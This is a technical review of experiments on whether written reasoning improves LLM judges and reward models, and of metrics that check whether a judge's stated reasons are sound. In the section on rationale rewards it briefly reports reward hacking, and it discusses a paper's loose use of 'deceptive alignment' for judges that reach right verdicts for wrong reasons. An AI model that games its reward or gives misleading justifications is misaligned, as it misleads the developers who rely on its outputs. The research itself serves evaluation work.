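In the test with false reference answers, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B followed the reference far more often than the ordinary version. This may be due to the reasoning it wrote before each verdict or to differences in training. Most comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning judges have the same confound.

Researchers have used four kinds of experiment to find out what reasoning contributes. People often call all of them ablations (experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes), but they measure different things:

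| Experiment | What the researchers compare | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Training without reasoning | A judge trained on reasoning and verdicts, and one trained on verdicts alone | The combined effect of learning from reasoning and writing it |
| Switching reasoning off | One trained judge, with and without its reasoning | The effect of writing the reasoning |
| Varying the length | Judges with more or less room to reason | Whether further reasoning adds anything |
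| Toggling an untrained judge | One general model, with its thinking mode on and off | The effect of reasoning in a model with no training as a judge |

The only way to isolate the effect of test-time reasoning in a judge trained to reason is to compare the same judge with reasoning switched on and off. Training on written judgements may improve a judge's verdicts even when it writes no reasoning, so a comparison with a differently trained judge can't separate the effect of training from that of reasoning at test time. However, a judge trained only to reason first may do badly when it has to answer immediately, which would make reasoning look more useful than it is.

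### Training with and without reasoning

Anugraha and colleagues retrained their 14-billion-parameter R3 model several times, each time leaving one component out of the training examples. The table also shows the same Qwen3 model before any training as a judge. (In MMLU-STEM, the judge says whether an answer to an exam question in science or maths is correct.)

| Training examples | RM-Bench | RewardBench | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-STEM |
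|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.5 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 94.5 |
| No short explanation | 83.1 | 90.2 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| No rubric | 76.3 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 91.9 |
| No reasoning trace | 71.2 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 88.2 |
| None (untrained) | 81.5 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 93.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning traces lowers the RM-Bench score by 12.3 points, compared with only 0.4 for leaving out the short explanation that follows each trace. Anugraha and colleagues keep the explanation because it makes the output easier to interpret.

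The judge trained without reasoning also does worse than the untrained model on all four tests, so this training made the model worse rather than just helping it less. Qwen3 models reason by default before they answer. Training on examples that go straight to the explanation and score probably made this one stop, in which case much of the drop comes from the missing reasoning at test time. But the change in the data may have done other damage too. For example, leaving out the rubrics lowers the score on RM-Bench by 7.2 points, even though RM-Bench contains only pairs of responses, and for pairs R3's rubric just restates that the better response wins.

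Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model behind RM-R1:

| Data | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| All pairs | Distillation, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| All pairs | Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| About 9,000 pairs | Verdicts only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
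| About 9,000 pairs | Distillation | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

Reasoning seems to add almost nothing on RewardBench, where RM-R1 scores only 0.5 points higher than the judge trained on verdicts, but on RMB the difference is 7.1 points. Training the verdict judge on about eight times as many pairs did not close the RMB gap, and its score there fell slightly.

The second row of the table comes closest to testing the reasoning itself. The judge in that row first learned to imitate written judgements and then to give verdicts directly. It scored no better on RMB than a judge trained without any reasoning. So either the benefit depends on writing the reasoning out at test time, or the later training erased what the judge had learned from the written judgements.

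Somewhat surprisingly, the largest gap is on RMB, which consists of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons rather than maths problems. This is possibly because GPT-4 labelled RMB. RM-R1 learned from rationales by Claude and o3, and a judge that imitates one strong language model's reasons may come to share another's preferences. The training methods also differ, since RM-R1 used reinforcement learning while the other judges imitated labels.

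### Switching reasoning off in a search task

A well-known result against reasoning at test time comes from a related task, passage reranking. A search engine fetches 100 passages with a fast method, and a language model then scores each one for relevance so that the best can move to the top. Like a pointwise judge, the reranker scores one text at a time.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained two rerankers at each of three sizes on the same 386,000 examples. One learned to write a chain of reasoning before answering "true" or "false", imitating DeepSeek-R1, while the other learned to answer directly. The team then switched off the reasoning reranker's reasoning by filling it in with a single sentence saying that the model had finished thinking.

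The measure, NDCG@10, is highest when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten. The training data came from MS MARCO, while BRIGHT is an unfamiliar benchmark of searches that require reasoning.

| Model size | Training | Reasoning at test | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Direct | No | 61.3 | 19.0 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | Yes | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | No | 56.7 | 11.6 |
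| 3B | Direct | No | 61.5 | 24.6 |
| 3B | Reasoning | Yes | 57.8 | 23.6 |
| 3B | Reasoning | No | 58.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B | Direct | No | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| 7B | Reasoning | Yes | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| 7B | Reasoning | No | 58.8 | 30.8 |

Switching reasoning off raised the largest model's score by 1.4 points on MS MARCO and 3 points on BRIGHT, even though the model had not been trained to answer directly. On BRIGHT, only the largest model improved, and the smallest lost 4 points.

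#### Why better decisions gave worse rankings

Jedidi and colleagues traced the problem to the scores. A passage's score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Once the model has written that a passage is relevant, it gives "true" a probability close to 1, even if the passage only touches on the question. On one of the MS MARCO test sets, the 7-billion-parameter model gave almost no scores between 0.1 and 0.9 when it reasoned, compared with 21.4% of scores when its reasoning was switched off.

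Suppose one passage answers the question fully, a second answers half of it and a third is off topic. Scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05 rank them correctly. If the model reasons first, the scores might be 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, and tiny differences decide which of the first two ranks higher.

Reasoning made the same model's scores less useful for ranking but made it a better yes-or-no classifier. With reasoning, its F1 score was higher on four of the five MS MARCO test sets, for example 73.2 compared with 70.2 on the first.

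In *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained newer Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. Among rerankers that score one document at a time, the versions without reasoning scored 9.0 and 6.1 points higher on BRIGHT. Reasoning made these models more likely to call a document relevant, which causes many errors when most documents are irrelevant. If 95 of 100 documents are irrelevant, a model that rejects 90% of those lets through nearly ten, compared with about five for a model that rejects 95%.

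Lu and colleagues also trained rerankers that read all the candidates together and output a ranking without scores. Direct versions still did better on BRIGHT, but by only 0.4 to 1.7 points, and GRPO training did not reverse the result. The much smaller gap fits the idea that most of the harm comes from the scores, although the training data also differed.

For reward models, the finding matters most when a judge scores responses one at a time and the developer uses the probability of "yes" as the score, as with the early generative verifiers. It matters less when a judge only chooses between two responses, because extreme probabilities do no harm if the choice is correct.

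### Switching reasoning off in a reward model

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* provides a similar test on a reward model proper. Its judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, compares two responses and learned from 20,000 pairs in two stages:

1. In the fast stage, the judge learns to name the better response, A or B, as the first token it writes. One loss term raises the probability of the right letter above that of the wrong one. Another, the negative logarithm of P(A) + P(B), discourages the judge from giving probability to any other token.
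2. In the slow stage, the developers add the word "tie" after the prompt, as if the judge had been unable to decide. The judge then reasons at length before its verdict, and GRPO rewards it for correct ones.

After both stages, the same weights can judge with or without reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter judge averages 77.6 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.2 with it. For the smaller judge, the averages are 76.9 and 81.5. The gain of the larger judge varies a great deal by subject:

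| Test section | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, maths | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench, code | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
| JudgeBench, maths | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | -0.7 |

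This judge was trained to answer both directly and after reasoning, so unfamiliarity with direct answers can't explain the gap. In the reranking test, the model was trained only to answer after reasoning, so this comparison is probably a fairer estimate of how much reasoning helps.

The slow stage also left the fast judgements almost unchanged. On RM-Bench, the larger judge's accuracy without reasoning was 80.1 before the slow stage and 80.2 after it. Whatever the judge learned from practising its reasoning, it could use only by writing the reasoning out. (A text that improves the verdict can still misstate the grounds for it.)

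Reasoning can apparently also make up for a lack of training data. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model trained on 26 million pairs, averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks. A judge trained on 20,000 pairs scores 5.6 points lower than that with fast judgements, but 1 point higher with slow ones.

### More room to reason

Chen and colleagues tested whether more reasoning improves accuracy further, using a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They set limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy across their three benchmarks rose clearly with the limit.

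However, each limit had its own judge, which was trained and tested under that limit. A judge with 512 tokens therefore had less room both to learn good reasoning and to use it. The result supports giving a judge plenty of tokens in both stages, but it doesn't show that an existing judge would improve if it were only given a higher token limit at test time.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that point in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*. They used existing reasoning models to evaluate both whole responses and their individual steps. The evaluators' accuracy rose steadily as they generated more reasoning tokens.

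They then used these evaluators to choose among several answers to the same problem, and found that using extra computing power for evaluation could improve the final answer as much as using it to generate more answers. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, eight independent attempts include at least one correct solution in 94% of cases. Sixty-four attempts nearly always include one, but that adds at most 6 percentage points. After the first eight, recognising the correct solution is the harder problem, and a more careful evaluator can help with that. Whether longer reasoning also makes a judge a better source of training rewards is a separate question.

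### Thinking mode in judges without special training

Many recent language models have a thinking mode that users can turn on and off, so researchers can compare the same weights with and without thinking. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, testing three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench and showing each pair of responses in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every size: from 52.0 to 62.0 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 67.6 to 77.9 for the 1.7-billion model and from 79.1 to 89.7 for the 4-billion model.

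Thinking did not rescue the smallest model on difficult material. It still scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, worse than guessing.

The team also tried to improve the judges without using thinking mode. For the largest model, these were the results:

| Addition to the basic prompt | Average accuracy | Computation, relative to the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts, combined | 80.0 | 3.0 |
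| Seven worked examples | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| A rubric | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking mode | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking gave the largest gain, though a rubric or a reference answer achieved about half of it at a lower cost. (The figure for the reference answer apparently leaves out the cost of having Claude write it.)

Thinking also made the judge's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. When Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, 86.6% of verdicts stayed the same without thinking and 91.8% with it. When they instead swapped the order of the responses, 83.4% stayed the same without thinking and 91.3% with it.

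Part of the improvement in order consistency follows from the higher accuracy. If a judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, one of its verdicts must be wrong, so a judge with 96% accuracy over both orders can change its verdict on at most 8% of pairs.

#### Where thinking doesn't pay

An average gain of 10 points could include tasks on which thinking makes no difference. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with thinking mode on and off, using RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, and broke down the results by subject. Thinking improved scores most in maths and code, relative to the extra computation. It helped little in safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered scores there.

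Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when a judge had to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a solution. It was redundant when the better response was obvious, and it sometimes did harm when the judge broadened the question and let irrelevant considerations affect the verdict.

They also found that choosing between the two modes helped less as the models grew, because larger judges already did better without reasoning. All the judges in these two comparisons are small by the standards of late 2026, so the gains may not be the same size for the strongest models.

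### Deciding when to reason

The measured overhead of reasoning depends on whether researchers count operations, tokens or seconds. Jayarao and colleagues count arithmetic operations, including those for reading the prompt, and find that a verdict with reasoning takes 1.8 times as many as a direct one. Zhang and colleagues count tokens and find that reasoning uses 3.4 to 11.2 times as many on three sets of preference pairs. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, a verdict from the larger judge takes 0.12 seconds without reasoning and 27 seconds with it, about 230 times as long. Reasoning is slow because a model writes it one token at a time, whereas it can process all the words of a prompt in parallel.

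Developers can reduce the cost by having the judge reason only about some pairs. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* gives a fast verdict first and then uses two measures of confidence to decide whether to continue:

```
gap     = |P(A) - P(B)|

leakage = average of -log P(token)
          over the 20 likeliest tokens other than A and B

reason if gap < 0.642 and leakage < 15.108
```

The gap is small when the judge rates the two responses similarly. The leakage measure falls when the judge gives more probability to tokens that aren't a verdict. Its threshold of 15.108 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3 in 10 million for each of those tokens. Both thresholds are average values on training pairs that the judge got right without reasoning, and they stay the same for every benchmark.

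For example, if the judge gives A a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.29, the gap is 0.41. If the leakage measure is also below its threshold, the judge then reasons. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04, the gap is 0.91 and the judge keeps its fast verdict.

The larger judge kept its fast verdict on 39% of 14,632 test cases. Only 214 of those 5,687 verdicts were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of them. Average accuracy was 84.3, practically the same as when the judge always reasoned, while token use fell by 22.5% and average time per case fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. The smaller judge also reasoned more often in subjects where reasoning helps. On RM-Bench, it kept its fast verdict on 83.4% of safety pairs but only 1.2% of code pairs.

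The second measure of confidence may not be worth having. With the gap alone, the larger judge would have used an average of 41% fewer tokens than if it had always reasoned, and its accuracy would have been only about 0.1 points lower.

#### What a perfect choice could gain

Reasoning also makes some verdicts worse. On JudgeBench, it corrected the larger judge's fast verdict in 25.7% of cases and replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in 18.1%. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* calculates that always choosing correctly between the fast and reasoned verdicts would raise accuracy to 90.3%, and concludes that better selection is the main opportunity for improvement.

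That ceiling probably can't be reached. If two judges guess independently, at least one of them is right on 75% of pairs, but nobody could know which one to trust. On JudgeBench, the judge was right only 65.1% of the time without reasoning, so some of those correct verdicts must be lucky guesses.

#### Choosing before the first verdict

RACER, a system from Zhang and colleagues, makes the choice earlier. It turns the prompt and both responses into an embedding, which a small network uses to decide which mode to run. The network learns from records of whether each mode judged a pair correctly and how many tokens it used. Training maximises the share of correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a set limit.

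A network trained on chat questions might overspend, or miss cases that need reasoning, once users start to send maths problems. RACER prepares for such changes by giving more weight to the training examples that went badly:

```
weight for accuracy = exp((average reward - reward) / temperature)
weight for cost     = exp((cost - average cost) / temperature)
```

Suppose three of four verdicts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the fourth is wrong and gets 0. The average reward is 0.75. At a temperature of 1, each correct verdict gets a weight of 0.78 and the wrong one gets 2.12, so the wrong one accounts for 48% of the total weight instead of 25%. A lower temperature would increase its share further.

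When allowed four times the compute of direct verdicts, RACER averaged 90.0% accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter judge. Three earlier methods for choosing between models scored between 86.8% and 88.9%. On data similar to its training data, RACER matched the accuracy of reasoning every time with about half the compute.

### Which tasks gain

Jayarao and colleagues' largest model and the smaller judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* are both built on Qwen3-4B, so their RewardBench results give a rough idea of when training can replace reasoning:

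| Section | Untrained, direct | Untrained, thinking | Trained, direct | Trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Reasoning (mostly maths and code) | 77.1 | 96.1 | 86.8 | 93.8 |

On hard chat, reasoning adds 18.7 points for the untrained judge. Training on preference pairs brings direct verdicts almost to the level the untrained judge reaches by reasoning, and reasoning then adds only 2.1 points. In the reasoning section, training closes only about half of the gap between the untrained judge's direct and reasoned verdicts, and the trained judge still gains 7 points when it reasons. The two teams used different prompts, which can change scores a lot. With another prompt, Anugraha and colleagues got 65.1 on hard chat and 89.7 on reasoning from the same untrained model. Still,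 the pattern agrees with the results by subject on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

Reasoning at test time plausibly improves the score because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If the first token has to be the verdict, the model must do all its checking in the computation for that one token. When it writes out its reasoning first, it can write down one result and use it in the next step.

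Suppose a response states that twelve shirts at $17 each cost $163 after a 25% discount. To check this, a judge has to multiply 12 by $17 to get $204, then take three quarters of that to get $153. Each step is easy, but the second depends on the result of the first. A judge has to keep track of more such results as solutions get longer.

Unlike checking arithmetic, judging whether a reply to a grieving customer sounds cold requires no intermediate calculation, and the wording that matters is already in the prompt. A judge can learn to recognise the difference between warm and cold replies directly from many examples. Writing an analysis may help it notice a particular phrase, but may also lead it to consider the reply's length or completeness, which have little to do with tone. The judge can detect a wrong step in arithmetic by redoing it, but it has no comparable way to check whether it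 has given too much weight to a polite opening.

By the same logic, reasoning should help with a chat response whenever the decision depends on something the judge can check, such as a word limit, a required format or a contradiction between two paragraphs. This may be why thinking helped the untrained judge so much on hard chat, where the worse response often looks good at first.

Safety questions often depend on a policy about what a model should refuse and how. Thinking raised the untrained judge's accuracy on them from 84.2 to 87.7, while a rubric that stated the policy raised it to 95.3 without thinking. The judge seems to have lacked the rules, which it could not work out by reasoning about the two responses.

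## Right verdict, wrong reasons

Reasoning can improve a judge's verdict even if the reasons the judge writes down are poor, so evaluators need to assess the reasons separately. A good rationale makes true claims about the responses, covers the differences that matter and supports the verdict. Rationale quality differs from accuracy, which concerns only whether the verdict is correct, and from faithfulness, which concerns whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

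Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Response A gives 1989 in a full paragraph, and Response B gives 1991 in one line. One judge always prefers longer answers, so it picks A, but it writes that B has the wrong year. Its verdict is accurate and its rationale is sound, but the year did not influence the choice. Another judge also picks A for its length and writes that A is longer. This rationale is poor but faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the choice. A reader can assess the quality of both rationales from the text alone, but not their faithfulness.

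Judges often reach correct verdicts for poor reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of HelpSteer3's human annotators. Critiques were flawed in about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. On maths problems, by contrast, models almost never reached a correct answer with invalid reasoning.

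### Counting the human reasons a judge finds

In February 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba published a more detailed measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call it rationale consistency. It is the share of the human annotators' reasons that the judge's rationale also contains. Their procedure for measuring it, MetaJudge, works like this:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair of responses into separate points, which the team calls atomic reasons. It keeps specific criticisms and drops vague, contradictory or repeated remarks. The test set has 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3, each with three to seven points.
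2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict.
3. A matching model, usually a version of Qwen3, compares the two lists. It gives each human reason a score from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully matched).
4. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason. The final score uses the pairing that gives the highest total.

```
rationale consistency = average over all examples of
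                        (total match score / number of human reasons)
```

The one-to-one rule prevents a sweeping remark, such as "Response A ignores the instructions", from earning credit for several separate faults.

In one example, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress" with a "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini:

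| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | Missed | Missed |
| A's ads are over 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Rationale consistency | 75% | 0% |

o3-mini gave B credit for its heading, its emoji and its clear labels. It treated the heading as evidence that B kept to the limit, without checking the length of either response. The last human reason counts against B, so a judge has to notice the winner's faults as well as the loser's to get full marks.

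The example also depends on how one reads the prompt's length limit. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters if the hashtags count, but the four together contain about 65 words. If the user meant 100 words, A kept to the limit and one of o3's reasons is wrong.

The team tested 19 models. The strongest had nearly the same accuracy but differed in rationale consistency, and even the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but had much lower rationale consistency. On 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators, the models ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to first.

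Wang and colleagues describe judges like o3-mini as showing "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so it can pursue different goals later. Wang and colleagues use it only to mean that a judge gives right answers for wrong reasons, and they did not test for intent to deceive.

### What verdict-only training does to the reasons

A verdict-only reward doesn't depend on the judge's reasons, so training with it can make those reasons worse. When the Qwen team trained a Qwen3 judge this way on HelpSteer3, the judge's rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing.

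The judge also gave different kinds of reasons after training. The share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Judges made vague statements more often, such as that the code "has a logical error", without saying where. The Qwen team thinks that careful checking adds little to the reward, so the judge drops it in favour of easier cues that predict the label almost as well.

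*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) reports a similar pattern in an earlier judge, Con-J, whose verdicts became less consistent with its rationales as it became more accurate during training. The paper suggests the same cause, a training signal that covered only the preference.

### A reward that includes the reasons

To counter this, the Qwen team multiplies the verdict reward by a reward for the reasons:

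```
rationale reward = (sum of the precision at each matching reason)
                   / number of human reasons

total reward     = rationale reward * verdict reward (1 or 0)
```

The rationale reward is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. The precision at a given position in the judge's list is the share of reasons up to that point that match a human reason. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists three, of which the first and third match. The precision is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. The rationale reward is the sum of these divided by the number of human reasons, which is (1 + 0.67) / 4, or 0.42. If the two matching reasons had come first and second, the reward would have been 0.50, so it is higher when the judge lists matching reasons first.

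This reward also helps with easy pairs, where a group of all-correct verdicts would otherwise provide no training signal. If four correct judgements receive rewards of 0.50, 0.42, 0.25 and 0 for their reasons, their advantages are 1.08, 0.67, -0.22 and -1.53. Training then favours the two with the best reasons.

Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons keeps the judge's verdicts consistent with its reasons. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. But with multiplication, a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns zero, the same as a wrong verdict, even if the judge found a valid reason that the annotators didn't mention.

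Another weakness of average precision is that adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers it. In the example with a reward of 0.42, a fourth reason would raise the reward to 0.60 if it matched and leave it unchanged if it didn't. The team limited judges to five reasons in the tests but not during training, so a judge could learn to write longer lists. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a measure that also penalises unmatched reasons. This was partly because rewarding only the share of human reasons found tended to lead to reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better).

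#### Effect on verdicts

The team trained two sizes of Qwen3 with and without the rationale reward and kept everything else the same:

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The RM-Bench gains of 2 to 3 points are small enough to be due to variation between training runs. The JudgeBench gains of 9.1 and 6.3 points are harder to explain that way, and they can't come from matching annotators' taste, since JudgeBench has objectively right answers. The team calls its results state of the art, but its comparison leaves out the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2, which is well ahead on RM-Bench and slightly behind on JudgeBench.

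Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on the HelpSteer3 examples. On creative writing it was 0.25, barely above the untrained model's 0.24. The judge may have partly learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to comment on, which would help less with other annotators and other kinds of text.

#### Effect on a policy

The Qwen team then used both 30-billion-parameter judges as reward models for the same policy. They tested the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests:

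| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.6 | 41.1 |
| Verdict-only judge | 19.1 | 62.0 |
| Judge trained on verdict and reasons | 21.2 | 69.1 |

The 7-point advantage in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the margins on hard prompts overlap. The team points out that creative prompts often contain requirements such as a word limit or a particular element. A judge that has stopped checking these would reward stories that ignore them. The verdict-only judge still achieved about three quarters of the total improvement in creative writing.

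### Spurious correctness

A second study from February 2026 asks a simpler question about each correct verdict: did the judge identify the decisive difference? Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as follows:

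```
spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failed rationale
                       / all correct verdicts

fidelity score       = correct verdicts with an approved rationale
                       / all examples
```

If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right but its rationales for 30 of those 75 fail, its spurious correctness is 40% (30 of 75) and its fidelity score is 45% (45 of 100).

To decide which rationales fail, Gemini 3 Pro compares each one with a reference rationale, which it has also written. For HelpSteer3, it merges the comments of three annotators. These are some of the results on that dataset:

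| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only reward | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 |

All seven judges are within about 4 points of each other on accuracy, but their rates of spurious correctness range from 6% to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is probably too favourable, because the model wrote the references and graded its own rationales against them.

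Verdict-only training again made the 14-billion-parameter model's reasons worse on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. The effect was less clear for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, but rose by about 1 to 2 points on the other two sets.

The R-Align judge earns a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, approves its rationale. This is stricter than the Qwen team's reward, which gives partial credit. The R-Align judge made fewer spurious judgements than the verdict-only judge in every comparison.

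#### References written from the answer

RewardBench 2 and PPE contain labels but no human explanations for them. For these datasets, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct label and asked it to explain why the preferred response was better. That explanation, which serves as the reference, may be a plausible justification rather than the best reason for the label.

*JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, ran into this problem. Its teacher model was given the correct judgment and at first wrote explanations that worked backwards from it. A stricter prompt made the teacher reason forwards from the facts. The student trained on the forward explanations predicted criminal sentences better, and its predictions changed more reliably when legal experts altered a decisive fact.

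#### Does fidelity predict a better policy?

Lai and colleagues also trained a Qwen3-8B policy with different judges and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the average was 59.1 for the untrained judge, 59.4 for the verdict-only judge and 61.7 for the R-Align judge. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7, in the same order.

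They report that a judge's fidelity score predicts the resulting policy's average far better than the judge's accuracy does, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.37 on HelpSteer3. But most of that gap seems to come from one judge, Reward Reasoning Model. It had above-average accuracy and the lowest fidelity score, and the policy trained with it got worse. The published averages for the other six judges give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor, but six judges built on two base models are too few to estimate the difference reliably.

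### DeCert: checking reasons without a reference

Both methods need reference reasons, which are expensive if people write them and questionable if a model does. In October 2026, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, introduced DeCert, which checks a rationale against the responses themselves. It gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness: are the claims true, and do the conclusions follow from them? A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
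- Coverage: does the rationale address the issues that matter? A language model lists up to six issues from the prompt and responses, without seeing the rationale or the verdict. Only valid claims count towards covering them.
- Decision support: do the judge's findings on the individual criteria justify its verdict?

Decision support uses fixed weights for the criteria. For code and science questions, for example, correctness counts for 40% and clarity for 15%. Each criterion that the judge has assessed gets +1 if it favours the chosen response, 0 for a tie and -1 if it favours the other response. DeCert assumes the worst about any criterion the judge has not assessed:

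```
margin           = sum of (weight * result) for assessed criteria
                   - sum of weights of criteria never assessed

decision support = (1 + margin) / 2
```

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and completeness 0.4. The judge finds A more correct, never mentions completeness, and chooses A. The margin is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, and decision support is 0.6. The verdict is safe because A would win even if B were more complete.

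If the judge had assessed completeness and found a tie, the margin would be 0.6 and decision support would rise to 0.8. If it had found B more complete, decision support would be 0.6, the same as when it did not assess completeness, so reporting a weakness in the preferred response does not lower the score compared with leaving it out. But if the judge had assessed only completeness and found A better, the margin would be 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 and decision support would be 0.4, because the part it left out could reverse the verdict.

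The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score can't be offset by the others. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Response A correctly says 6.62 hours. Response B makes a mistake in converting units and says about 5 minutes. Two rationales both choose A, but one of them describes B's answer as "factually correct" and prefers A mainly for its presentation:

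| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the conversion error | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Accepts B's answer as correct | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Both get full marks for decision support because their stated findings favour A. DeCert distinguishes them only by checking whether those findings are true and address the main issue.

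#### Training with the scores

Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgements for each of about 12,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3. They ranked every judgement with a correct verdict above every judgement with a wrong one, and ordered judgements with the same verdict by rationale score. They first trained the judge to imitate the best judgements, then used DPO to train it on pairs of better and worse ones. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs, both verdicts were correct, so the two judgements differed only in the quality of their reasons.

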